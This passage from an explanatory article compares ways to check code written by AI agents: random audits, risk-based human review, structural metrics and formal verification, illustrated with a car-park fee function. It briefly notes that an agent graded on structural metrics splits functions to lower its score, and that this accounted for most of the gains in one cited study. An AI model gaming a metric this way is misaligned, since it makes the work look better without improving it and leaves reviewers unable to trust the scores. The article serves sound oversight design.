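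The same method works for defects, but it requires large samples when defects are rare. If 100 of 1,000 changes are defective, and review lets 28 of those through while rejecting no sound changes, about 3% of the merged changes are defective. A team would need to audit about 100 merged changes for a 95% chance of including even one defective change. Showing that a new reviewer had cut the number from 28 to 16 would take a sample of roughly 2,000 merged changes from each reviewer, old and new. Random audits are therefore much better suited to exposing a widespread failure than to measuring small improvements.

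They also catch mistakes in choosing which changes people should read. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most low-risk changes at his company ship without human review, while changes to payments, permissions or database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area. This is a sensible use of scarce attention if the risk is judged correctly, but 68% of the LeadDev respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. If people read only the changes marked as risky, they will never find out which of the others were risky too. Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits, and an engineer can understand a program thoroughly and still overlook a bug in it.

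**Structural metrics** can cover every change with almost no compute, and they are the only automatic check here that responds to the table of fees. They work best for flagging changes for a person to review. If merging depended on them, the agent would have an incentive to split functions until the score falls. Such splitting accounted for most of the improvement in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. SlopCodeBench also found almost no link between erosion and failure at the next step, so a poor score alone is weak grounds for rejecting code.

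**Formal verification** uses proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. A person or model writes a specification in a precise mathematical language, stating, for example, that for every whole number of hours from 1 to 24, the fee is 4 plus 2 for each hour after the first. A program then checks a proof that the code meets the specification for all those inputs. It doesn't matter which model wrote the code or the proof, because the checker applies fixed rules of logic and doesn't have a language model's gaps in knowledge.

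The specification still has to be right. If the agent writes it and wrongly assumes that part-hours are free, the proof will show only that the function always follows that rule. People would therefore have to read the specification carefully, which is worthwhile when it is much shorter than the code but much harder when the requirements are vague or keep changing. Proof is therefore better suited to small, critical parts, such as permission checks or payment rules, than to a whole product. It also doesn't assess how the code is structured. Both car-park functions satisfy the same specification, so either could be proved correct.
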